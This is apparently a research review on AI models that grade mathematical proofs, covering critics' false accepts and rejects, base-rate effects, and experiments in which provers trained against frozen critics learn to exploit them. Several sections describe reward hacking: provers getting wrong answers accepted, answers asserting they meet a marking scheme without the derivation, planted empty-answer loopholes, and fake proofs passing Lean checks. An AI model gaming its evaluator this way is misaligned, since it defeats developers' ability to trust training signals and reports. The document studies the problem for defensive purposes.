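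GPT-5.5 was stricter on harder mathematics. On 91 proofs of problems at the level of doctoral examinations, it accepted only 53% of the correct ones, compared with 79% on the full set. Kong and colleagues also compared 11 models as provers and as critics on these problems. Models that wrote better proofs were much better at rejecting wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they also tended to reject more correct ones. The correlation between proving ability and the balanced score was only 0.21, so a newer model that proves more theorems will not automatically be a better critic.

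### The errors critics miss and invent

GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted 112 proofs in AdvancedMathBench. In 51 of them, a step needed an argument and had none. Another 15 had calculation mistakes, and 14 left out a case or stopped before reaching the conclusion. In 11, the prover had misread the problem. Another 11 cited the wrong earlier step for a correct statement, an error many referees would forgive.

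The critic wrongly rejected 95 proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. Typically the proof had skipped a routine step or used an equivalent definition, and the critic called this a serious error. In one example, a critic rejected a valid argument about stability for using a standard approximation without deriving it. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the much smaller model that Kong and colleagues started from, tended to be too lenient, wrongly rejecting only 17 proofs and wrongly accepting 251.

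Critics' most common mistakes, both in accepting flawed proofs and in rejecting correct ones, are about gaps. A critic has to decide whether any reader could fill a missing step or whether the proof fails there. The 109 mathematicians who judged the integral of 1/x also disagreed about this. A critic can reduce one kind of mistake by becoming stricter or more lenient, but to reduce both it has to work out whether the gap can be filled, which may be as hard as proving that part of the theorem.

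Smaller studies have found the same pattern. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes 13 mistakes by an AI completeness checker. In 10 of them, the checker accepted a solution that lacked an important step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested critics on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them wrong. Critics with ordinary instructions repeatedly accepted wrong proofs. They also reported nonexistent gaps in correct proofs, or complained about notation that specialists take for granted. The researchers' own system, which confirms each flaw before reporting it, found the fatal error in all 10 wrong proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 correct ones. It stopped at unstated conventions in the other three. That is a very good result, but 21 proofs are too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

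### Research papers and the newest models

Whole papers are harder to use as tests because nobody knows all their errors. This makes false alarms difficult to count, since an objection that matches no known error could be wrong or could identify a mistake the author never noticed. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers that their authors had later corrected, with 109 known errors in total. On contest proofs, eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini with ordinary instructions found about 90% of the wrong steps. On the papers, the same approach found clearly fewer errors than a method that first rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks.

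For the newest models, the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches a proof for possible errors at several levels of detail and then checks each one. They ran it with frontier models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. In all 11, the system found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions survived revision.

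The system also found a mistake in an early version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers had missed it, and so had 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. If each round had even a one-in-four chance of catching the mistake, 12 independent rounds would all miss it only about 3% of the time, so a shared blind spot seems more likely than bad luck. Cases like this show that the newest critics miss real errors, but they don't show how often.

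### When correct proofs are rare

Suppose a critic accepts 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, which is better than any of the general-purpose models in AdvancedMathBench. As with GPT-5.5's error rates earlier, the value of its approval depends on the mix of proofs. Here is what happens with 10,000 of them:

| Correct proofs among those checked | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
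|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

The critic's accuracy is 95% in every row. When only 1 proof in 100 is correct, a useless critic that rejects everything is 99% accurate.

Attempts at hard open problems are much more like the lower rows. A problem is usually open because good attempts have failed, and a model can easily produce thousands more attempts. Model outputs also rarely acknowledge failure. Of more than 1,700 wrong solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues examined, only 114 stated that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3. The rest were presented as finished proofs. If a conjecture is false, it has no correct proof, so the roughly 50 proofs this critic would accept out of 1,000 attempts would all be wrong.

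In Google DeepMind's Erdős search, only 6.5% of the judged candidates were meaningfully correct. That share should rise as provers improve, and a proof that the same critic approves will then be more likely to be correct. But people will also move on to harder problems, where correct proofs will again be rare.

Nie and colleagues turn this into a measure of how much work is left for experts. Let p be the share of proofs that are correct, a the share of wrong proofs that the critic accepts, and r the share of correct proofs that it rejects. For each correct proof that gets through, the average number of accepted proofs an expert must read is

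1 + (1 − p)a / (p(1 − r)).

With p = 0.01 and the critic in the table, this comes to 6.2, compared with 100 without a critic. The critic therefore saves a lot of reading, even though most of what it accepts is wrong.

On research-level proofs, the best version of Nie and colleagues' critic rejected 62.3% of wrong proofs while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. If 1 proof in 100 were correct, an expert would have to read about 40 accepted proofs to find each correct one. The researchers deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a critic's ability, so stronger models may do better. But they chose the rejection cut-off using the same proofs they tested on, which makes the result somewhat optimistic.

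A critic needs a much lower error rate to certify proofs than to sort them. If only 1 in 100 proofs is correct, the critic can accept only about one wrong proof in 2,000 for 95% of the accepted proofs to be correct. To demonstrate a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would need to run the critic on about 6,000 wrong proofs and have it accept none. The Open Proof Corpus has roughly 2,900 wrong proofs, nearly all of them from contests.

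## What happens when a prover is trained against a critic?

A fixed test set measures a critic's error rate only on the proofs it contains, but training changes the prover's proofs. Training rewards any proof the critic accepts, so false accepts can become more common. A critic that was accurate at the start can therefore be wrong most of the time by the end, even though the critic itself hasn't changed.

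When correct proofs are rare, most of the proofs a critic accepts can be wrong, and training rewards the prover for every accepted proof. If a critic accepts one correct proof and three wrong ones that share a trick, such as writing "clearly" in place of the hard step, training rewards the trick three times as often as it rewards correct mathematics.

### Selection without training

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a prover makes many attempts and people keep whatever the critic accepts. If a critic passes 1% of wrong proofs and the prover writes 64 wrong proofs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. With 300 wrong proofs it is about 95%.

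This calculation treats the attempts as independent. In practice, one model's attempts at a problem resemble each other, so the critic may wrongly accept none of the 64 on most problems and 20 on a few. The chance of at least one false accept on a given problem is then below 47%, but when one occurs, the user may see 20 proofs that agree, which looks like confirmation.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of selection on programming problems, where hidden tests show whether a program works. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them itself. Picking a program that the model had accepted, instead of a random one, raised the share of chosen programs that passed the tests only from 27% to 29%. The share that the model accepted rose much more, so the gap between the two shares grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

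### The overoptimisation curves

The standard account of this problem, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), predates learned proof critics. It examines how far a language model can be optimised to raise a reward model's score before its answers get worse. Having people grade the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

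At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy's score went on rising. For best-of-n selection, in which the proxy picks its highest-scoring answer from n attempts, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gold score minus the starting model's average gold score. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point, and is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL is the average, over answers sampled from the optimised model, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is than it was under the starting model. Roughly, α is the gain per unit of distance without any erosion, and β is how fast that gain erodes as d grows. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

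For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 64 attempts gives a KL of about 3.2 and a d, its square root, of about 1.8. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it would be best to choose from about 150 attempts, and choosing from many more would make the answers worse. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 attempts, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

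"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" connects α and β to different failures. Noise in the score affects α. A noisy score overrates the answers it ranks highest, so the real gain is smaller than the apparent one, but there is still a gain. The β term covers a more serious failure, in which answers are unlike anything in the reward model's training data and the link between score and quality breaks down. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a stronger critic should let training go further before the proofs get worse, but they would still get worse eventually.

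Retraining the reward model along the way should help too. Under some simplifying assumptions, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k if developers split the same distance into k equal stages and collect fresh labels at each. This supports retraining the critic on the prover's newest proofs, as Shao and colleagues did. But the calculation assumes the fresh labels are correct, and DeepSeek's automatic labels may not always have been.

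These curves come from experiments with general chatbot instructions, in which one model stood in for human judgement. Gao and colleagues also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the pattern may not hold for models that can.

### Small provers and frozen critics

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang studied the same question in mathematics by training two small provers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The critics were ordinary language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and Wang did not update them during training. Each critic saw a problem and a worked solution, but no reference answer, and had to say yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. The more strongly the critic leaned towards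 yes, the higher the prover's reward.

Here is what happened to the smaller prover on the test problems after 150 training steps. It started at 33% correct in every row.

| Critic | Answers accepted at the start | Answers accepted at the end | Answers correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 60% | 91% | 11% |
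| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 59% | 94% | 21% |

By the end of training, the weakest Qwen2.5 critic accepted nearly all of the prover's answers, but the prover got only 9% of the problems right. The 7B Qwen2.5 critic was much more robust, but its false-accept rate on the answers the prover wrote during training still rose from 16% to 47%.

These results differ from the Gao curves, in which the real score improves first. In Wang's experiments, no pairing of prover and critic raised average test accuracy by more than about 4 percentage points at any stage, which is within the noise for 200 problems. The critics had weaknesses from the start, and the provers learned to exploit them without first getting better at arithmetic.

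One accepted answer shows how ordinary the mistakes were. The problem asked how many pictures Randy, Peter and Quincy drew altogether if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger prover correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B critic gave this answer 0.82 out of 1.

An AI agent and Wang read 220 answers that had fooled a critic. In 127 of them the first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, and in 54 it was an arithmetic slip. Another 28 misread a quantity in the problem, and a few turned out to be right or debatable. The answers were fluent and confident, and mostly no longer than the wrong answers that critics rejected. None contained strange strings of symbols that a simple filter could have caught.

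To test whether the provers were too small to learn from this amount of training, Wang repeated it with a "gold" reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right. The larger prover's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so its failure to improve under the critics was due to the critics. The smaller prover gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the critics is weak evidence about them. Its fall to 9% is stronger evidence, because with the gold reward it still got 32% right after 150 steps.

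The study also found that rising accuracy on the training problems can mislead anyone monitoring such a run. Accuracy rose early in training in 11 of the 12 pairings, and the smaller prover's went from 24% to 39% under the 3B critic. But a prover samples its answers with some randomness during training, so its accuracy can rise because it gives its most likely answer more consistently. Wang checked four of the pairings with a rise and found that this accounted for most of the gain, while the provers' most likely answers had not detectably improved.

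Wang mainly wanted to know whether the speed of this failure depends on how good the critic is or on how far it is ahead of the prover. This matters a lot for superhuman mathematics, since a prover may overtake every available critic. Two comparisons planned in advance count against the second explanation. In one, a critic 6.3 times the size of its prover took about 26 steps to reach the point of accepting half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. A larger and more accurate critic, only 4.9 times the size of its prover, took about 90 steps. Critics that were better at telling right from wrong answers at the start were also less deeply fooled by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

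But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one pairing had a critic smaller than its prover. That critic could solve about as many problems as the prover and came from a different model family, so the pairing was a poor test of what happens when a prover becomes more capable than its critic. Wang cites a study of debate by Kenton and colleagues (2026) in which the critic was weaker than the prover, and weakening it further made the hacking faster.

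These critics had to answer yes or no without working anything out. A critic that wrote out 5 + 8 + 28 would probably have caught the mistake, and modern proof critics do write out their reasoning. The false-accept rates are therefore a poor guide to how often DeepSeek's critic would accept a wrong proof.

### The same pattern in other runs

Zhou got a similar result when a model trained on its own verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school problems, judged the answers, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Acceptance rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by not letting the model reason before it answered.

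Zhou gave the original critic the prover's wrong answers from before and after training. The critic accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The number of wrong answers had hardly changed, so training had made the errors more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the critic's acceptance rate did not change and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

Chance also affects the outcome. With a different model, Google's Gemma 3, the critic's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two, though the runs differed only in their random seed. A single run without such a rise is therefore weak evidence that a critic is safe to train against.

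A prover's true score can collapse even when the critic is given the correct answer to every problem, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The collapse came as the training updates were getting larger. They prevented it by penalising large updates, which steers the prover away from answers whose reward would change sharply if the answer changed a little. However, they do not show that the penalty works when a critic accepts a mistake however it is worded. A skipped case in a proof may well be such a mistake, since rephrasing the proof does not restore the case.

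### Which flaw does a prover exploit first?

A critic may have dozens of weaknesses, and a prover may never find most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed in November 2026 that one can predict which weakness a prover will exploit first. Training can reinforce a flaw only if the prover produces it and the critic accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

exposure = N × s × a.

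At the start of training, a flaw should earn N × s × a rewards per step, where N is the number of answers the prover writes in each step, s is the share of those answers that contain the flaw before training, and a is the chance that the critic accepts an answer with that flaw.

The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using one prover with 1.5 billion parameters and seven critics that compared its final answer with a reference. The flaws were 14 kinds of empty answer that critics sometimes mark as correct, such as a single opening brace. The prover almost never wrote these unprompted (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers added them to its earlier training data at different rates.

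A flaw counted as exploited once the critic was accepting wrong answers containing it clearly more often than at the start. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the flaw with the highest exposure was exploited first. The flaw that the critic accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of the 12, and the flaw that the prover produced most often in only 2.

Six further runs planted just two flaws each, so that exposure pointed to one of them and a single rate pointed to the other. Exposure was right every time. Here are two of those runs, both with the same critic and N = 256:

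| Run | Flaw | Share of answers | Chance of acceptance | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | yes |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

Flaw B is equally good at fooling the critic in both runs, but it prevails only in the run where it is a bit less rare. Exposure also predicts the timing, since doubling it roughly halves the number of steps before the flaw starts to spread rapidly. Exposure does not predict what happens afterwards. In several runs, a second flaw that the critic accepted even more often later overtook the first.

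The results help explain why accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to whether provers will exploit a critic. One of the critics was a further-trained version of another. The extra training raised its accuracy on the prover's ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but also raised the share of problems on which it accepted an opening brace from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, provers exploited the more accurate critic in all three runs and the original in one of three.

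Lyu and colleagues tested one small prover and only flaws they already knew about, and they saw exploitation only when they planted those flaws. The formula is more worrying for mistakes that provers make on their own than for an opening brace, which is no danger to a proof critic. Suppose a prover skips a hard step in 10% of its proofs and the critic accepts one in five of those. With 256 proofs per training step, the exposure is about 5, higher than for any flaw in the table. Unsupported steps were also the largest group among GPT-5.5's false accepts in AdvancedMathBench. We don't yet know whether the formula holds for such gaps, but a team could estimate both rates before training.

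### Why hard problems are riskier

In the main runs, the prover exploited the critics only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight tries before the experiment, and never on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. The critics accepted the planted flaws about equally often on both kinds, but each acceptance was worth more on the hard problems.

This follows from how relative scores are calculated. If six of eight proofs pass, each of the six receives a push of +0.58, but if only one passes, it receives +2.65. A wrong proof that fools the critic on an easy problem is one success among many, but on a hard problem it may be the only one. It then gets a push more than four times as strong, and the program pushes the prover away from its other attempts. In the experiment, an accepted flaw was worth about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. The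 two sets of problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

Zhou gives another reason, which has to do with how much room there is for error. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the critic's false-accept rate and r its false-reject rate. The share that the critic accepts then exceeds the share that is correct by

(1 − p)a − pr,

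which can never be more than 1 − p. When only 20% of answers are correct, the critic can overstate the prover's success by up to 80 percentage points, and in Zhou's main experiment it overstated it by 74. When Zhou let the model reason first and 84% of its answers were correct, the limit was 16 points and the actual figure was 9.

Developers can avoid the worst of this by leaving out problems that are far too hard. Qu and colleagues, who trained the small prover QED-Nano, made 128 attempts at each problem and dropped the problems on which none succeeded. But they judged success with the same critic that later supplied the reward. If a critic accepts 1% of wrong proofs, it has a 72% chance of accepting at least one of 128 wrong attempts. A filter like this can therefore keep problems on which every reward is a mistake. When the training problems are open problems, where p is close to zero,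 these may be the only ones left.

### Evidence from full proofs

Nearly all of these experiments judge success by a final answer, because a computer can check thousands of answers with very little computation. But a prover could learn to write worse and worse arguments for true theorems. This is the failure that matters most for proofs, and checking only the conclusions would not detect it.

Direct measurements on full proofs are scarce. The ideal study would save copies of a prover at several stages of training, have each copy prove the same theorems, and compare the critic's scores with those of experts who did not know which copy wrote which proof. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* gives the obvious reason researchers seldom run such studies.

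According to that 2026 paper, experts cannot grade at the scale an experiment requires, so researchers use a model as the grader. It also cites work by Dang and colleagues (2026) in which a system kept refining its proof until it settled on a wrong solution that both the solver and the system's own grader judged essentially correct.

Formal proofs can avoid the cost because Lean can supply the ground truth. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict whether Lean would accept a complete formal proof. Their main critic was right on 87.8% of 68,932 proofs. It accepted 97.4% of the correct ones, which implies it also accepted about 19% of the wrong ones. They then trained a prover using Lean's verdicts, substituting the critic's prediction whenever Lean had not finished checking in time. After one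 pass through the training problems, this prover solved 62.2% of a standard test set on its first attempt, compared with 62.4% for a prover trained on Lean's verdicts alone.

So a critic with many false accepts did no visible harm there, but Lean was still supplying verdicts alongside it, and the training was short. Lean-based rewards can also have loopholes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports a sudden surge in its prover's pass rate around step 80, traces it to fake proofs that the checks had let through, and repairs the reward.

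The best evidence that training against a critic can work for proofs in prose is still the near-perfect Putnam score that experts gave DeepSeekMath-V2. A prover that had mainly learned to fool its critic could not have earned that score. Qu and colleagues also saw their prover's scores on two proof benchmarks rise along with its training reward. This is reassuring to the extent that each benchmark's grader has different weaknesses from the training critic.

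At the 2026 olympiad, by contrast, the NVIDIA system's own critics and the jury of outside models overrated two of its proofs. All of these results come from finished systems, so they can show that a critic is wrong about a proof, but not whether training made that kind of mistake more common.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied answers to medical and science questions rather than proofs, scoring them every 25 training steps with both the training critic and a panel of stronger models. When the critic was weak, its score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger critic, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time before training, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

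*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a form of hacking that would easily carry over to proofs. As training went on, answers increasingly included claims that they met the marking scheme, even when they lacked the required derivation, and the critic could still give them high marks. Their scores fell when another model regraded them and was told to ignore these claims and quote the text that met each requirement.

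A proper study of contest-level proofs looks feasible. Suppose training doubled a critic's false-accept rate from 10% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need about 200 wrong proofs from the beginning of training and 200 from the end. Experts would have to mark more than 400 proofs to find them, but the graders of the Open Proof Corpus marked over 5,000. A similar study of research mathematics looks less feasible because so few experts can mark the proofs.

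## How do the failures of referees and critics differ?

Referees and critics often fail to catch the same kind of error, a missing step that looks routine. They differ more in how fast authors can learn to exploit this weakness and in whether anyone notices the mistake later. These differences are largest between a journal referee and a critic whose scores are used to train a prover.

| | Journal referee | Critic that trains a prover |
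|---|---|---|
| How the author adapts | Over a career, from a few reports a year | Within one training run, from thousands of scores |
| Errors in common with other checkers | Some, through shared habits and deference to reputation | Probably more, especially between runs of one model |
| Attempts at one theorem | One journal at a time | Dozens or hundreds at once |
| After acceptance | A few theorems get heavy use, most get little attention | The score changes the prover, and perhaps nobody reads the proof |
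| Who answers for a mistake | The author, by name | Whoever releases the proof |

### Is human error random?

Referees and critics may both make random mistakes and systematic ones. A mistake is random if another reading would probably catch it. If each referee misses 10% of errors at random, two referees together miss only 1%. But if every referee misses the same kind of error, and that kind makes up 10% of the total, any number of referees will still miss 10%. You couldn't distinguish these cases by looking at one referee at a time.

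Human mistakes are partly random. When two graders of the Open Proof Corpus disagreed, usually one had overlooked an error that the other saw. But many readers can also miss the same error, as they did for eleven years with Kempe's proof, and whole study groups failed to notice that one of Voevodsky's lemmas was false.

Deference to reputation also pushes readers in the same direction. In three experiments reported in *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) found that in some situations both students and research mathematicians rated an argument as more persuasive when it carried an expert's name. They suggest that the name matters only to readers who are already unsure about the argument, but those are the readers most likely to look again and find the gap. A second referee who sees the same name will be swayed in the same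 way.

Approval by one reader can make the next less careful, and ten readers who all trust the referee add very little to the referee's own check. In 2011 Weber and Mejía-Ramos reported on interviews with 17 mathematicians about how they read proofs. As *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* recounts, one of the three strategies they identified was to rely on people who had already read the proof, such as reviewers.

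Critics' mistakes are partly random too. In Kong and colleagues' tests, eight passes rejected more wrong proofs than one did. The systematic part of their error is probably larger than it is for people, because every run comes from the same model, whereas two referees usually have different teachers and specialities. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give the same flawed proofs to many referees and many critics, then count the errors that each group missed entirely.

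### Authors who learn what gets through

Mathematicians also learn what referees let pass, such as which steps they can call "well known", but they learn slowly. Someone who submits three papers a year for forty years gets about 120 reports, from many different people, and can seldom tell from them which sentence convinced the referee. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a prover got 256 verdicts from one critic in a single training step.

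Another difference is that a frozen critic stays the same, so it keeps rewarding a trick that fools it for as long as training lasts. A trick that gets past one referee may fail with the next, and an editor who discovers it will be warier of that author. Mathematicians also have reasons to care about more than acceptance, since their next paper may depend on the theorem being true, whereas a prover is trained only to raise its score.

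Refereeing is vulnerable to repeated attempts as well. An author can send a rejected paper to another journal without fixing it. If each referee independently passes a fifth of wrong proofs, a wrong proof sent to five journals has about a two-thirds chance of being accepted by one. Delay mostly protects the literature, since five rounds of refereeing can take years. In a small field, the paper may also reach the same referee twice.

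A prover can try again immediately. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result in OpenAI's October release cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price, 300 attempts at one problem would cost $30,000 to $300,000, which a company might well pay for a famous theorem. If all 300 proofs were wrong, even a critic that rarely accepts a wrong proof would probably accept at least one.

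### How theorems come to be trusted

Refereeing is an early check on a theorem. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a proof alone does little to make mathematicians believe a theorem. They become more confident as they explain the proof to colleagues, put it in their own words, generalise the theorem and use it elsewhere. Each of these activities is another chance to find an error. For instance, a false lemma may lead to a contradiction, or someone trying to teach the proof may find that a vague step doesn't work.

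One of their examples shows that checking a proof directly can fail to settle whether it is correct. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's work, though both had strong reasons to look for one. The evidence shifted only when a third group proved the American result in a different way. A referee has much the same task as those groups, but with less motivation and no sign that a mistake exists.

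The paper's real target was the formal verification of computer programs. De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would read the long, dull proofs involved, so people could only believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". They also ruled out fully automatic verification, a forecast that looks poor after the machine-written formal proofs of 2026. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered them in a *Letter to the Editor* in 1979, later wrote that they had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions about verification.

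Their account of how mathematicians come to believe a theorem doesn't depend on that forecast. It identifies a real advantage of refereeing, which is that readers may still catch a mistake the referee missed. When a critic accepts a wrong proof in training, the developers may keep only the score, and the prover learns to repeat the mistake.

But De Millo and colleagues acknowledge that few theorems get this further scrutiny. They cite Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and add that most are ignored and only a tiny fraction come to be believed by any sizeable group. For an ordinary theorem, it is therefore fairer to compare a critic with a single referee whose decision nobody revisits.

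### The case against mass-produced proofs

In their 2026 paper, DeMillo and Lipton apply the old argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. They argue that it also applies to proofs checked by Lean, because the formal statement may be wrong, the checking software may have bugs, and nobody learns anything from an unreadable proof, even if it is correct. They also worry about a "Single Point of Collapse", in which an undetected mistake in a shared library could support any number of false theorems, since anything can be proved from one false statement.

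The danger is greater with critics than with Lean, and training could make it worse. Mathematicians who derive nonsense from a lemma go back and look for the mistake, but a prover rewarded for accepted proofs has no incentive to do so. If the critic accepts a false lemma, hard theorems become easy to prove with it, so proofs that cite it will tend to score well and training will make the citation more common. Repeated use of the lemma would then spread the error instead of exposing it, unless developers also rewarded a model for finding contradictions.

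*SP-03* (2026), one of the cases DeMillo has been collecting on his blog, Number 10, describes Left to Solve, a website that invites people to use their AI agents on any of 45,232 open problems. Press coverage on 1 December credited the site with 2,616 solutions. According to DeMillo, thousands of entries that passed the mechanical check still need adjudication, and many have turned out to address the wrong question. The site has accumulated proofs faster than qualified people can interpret them, much as he and Lipton predicted.

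They also complain that nobody has to defend a mass-produced proof. The forensic psychiatrist Fukui (2026) points out in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that the American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines give the author primary responsibility for correctness. A referee who passes a wrong proof faces little public accountability, so replacing the referee with a critic changes accountability less than replacing the author with a prover. OpenAI's manuscripts list only the company as author. Levent Alpöge put his name to the Riemann proof, but wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding it.

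DeMillo and Lipton suggest that AI companies submit a result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and send someone who can explain it and take questions. This would be a good test of one important theorem, but no meeting has room for 722 such talks. Errors also do less damage to a reputation when a release is large, because three withdrawals out of 722 papers look like a good record, while three out of five would be a disaster for a mathematician.

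### Machines in the social process

The best reply to DeMillo and Lipton is that the social process is slow to correct errors and machines can help with it. Voevodsky, for example, went on believing his false theorem with Kapranov for 22 years.

Models can already do much of the work that De Millo and colleagues described. They look for counterexamples in hundreds of papers at a time, and they could also test a theorem's consequences, as Dimitrov did by hand for Mochizuki's theorem. Fukui describes how soon this sort of work began after the Riemann proof. Within five days there was a rewrite about 150 times shorter. Sutherland linked the theorem to inequalities in ordinary arithmetic that hold exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Three days after the certification, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a collaborative project whose aims include a proof that people can read.

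Just after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, revealed that Alessandro Masullo of Stanford had written a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis without AI. According to Number 10's *SP-02* (2026), the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reviewing it for months and said it was still "undergoing major revision". DeMillo defends the delay by arguing that "genuine mathematical peer review interrogates the ideas". But readers using AI models reported problems within hours of the draft's appearance, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

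The episode shows that the models can join in the questioning that DeMillo values. It doesn't show that they were better readers, because Conrad may already have known about those problems and some of the reports may have been false alarms. The models are less able to replace mathematicians' understanding. Mathematicians often find out whether they have understood a proof by restating it in their own words, and they can then apply its method to other problems, but a model may paraphrase a faulty step as smoothly as a sound one.

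### Is believing a machine an appeal to authority?

In his essay Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes theorems Lean has checked, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By the standard he takes from Descartes, he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees that this is impossible, and the failed attempt convinces them. Lean does the sceptical questioning mechanically, so a person who reads only the verdict misses that experience.

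Friedman is right about this, but the same is true of refereeing. Anyone who cites a published theorem without reading its proof relies on the author and the referee. Applied strictly, his standard would rule out nearly every use of the classification of finite simple groups. He distinguishes understanding a proof from taking somebody's word for it, and someone who relies on a Lean check or a referee's report is doing the second.

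An outsider can question a critic's failures more easily than a referee's. A referee's report is usually private, and repeating the work means finding another expert with days to spare. The astrophysicist Angela Collier mocked the Riemann proof as something nobody could check. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, sunshowers (2026) replied that people can check it, because Lean is meant to separate a statement's validity from anyone's understanding of it. Dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines within a day. Fukui concludes that trust has moved from one person's judgement of another to a small, public procedure that anyone can repeat.

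Fukui had experienced both. He had submitted a proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The referee said that proofs of this claim almost always contain an error and advised him to formalise his in Lean, but didn't look for the error. Formalising it made him state an assumption that his manuscript had skipped. He had shown that certain polynomials were not squares of polynomials, but he needed to know that their values were never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. The referee had made a good forecast about papers of this kind, but Fukui found out what was missing from his own by formalising it.

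A learned critic is as easy to rerun as Lean, but getting the same verdict again shows only that the critic is consistent. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) explain that people can trust Lean's kernel to check the output of an unreliable search because the kernel is small and independent of that search. A critic is a large model that may share its origins with the prover or have supplied the scores the prover learned from. Trusting its approval is therefore less like trusting Lean than like trusting a referee on whom the author has had thousands of chances to practise.

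Friedman's objection matters less when a critic rejects a proof and gives a counterexample, which a mathematician can check without taking anyone's word for it. If the critic reports no errors, the mathematician has nothing comparable to check.

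## Do more checks, more critics or debate make a critic harder to fool?

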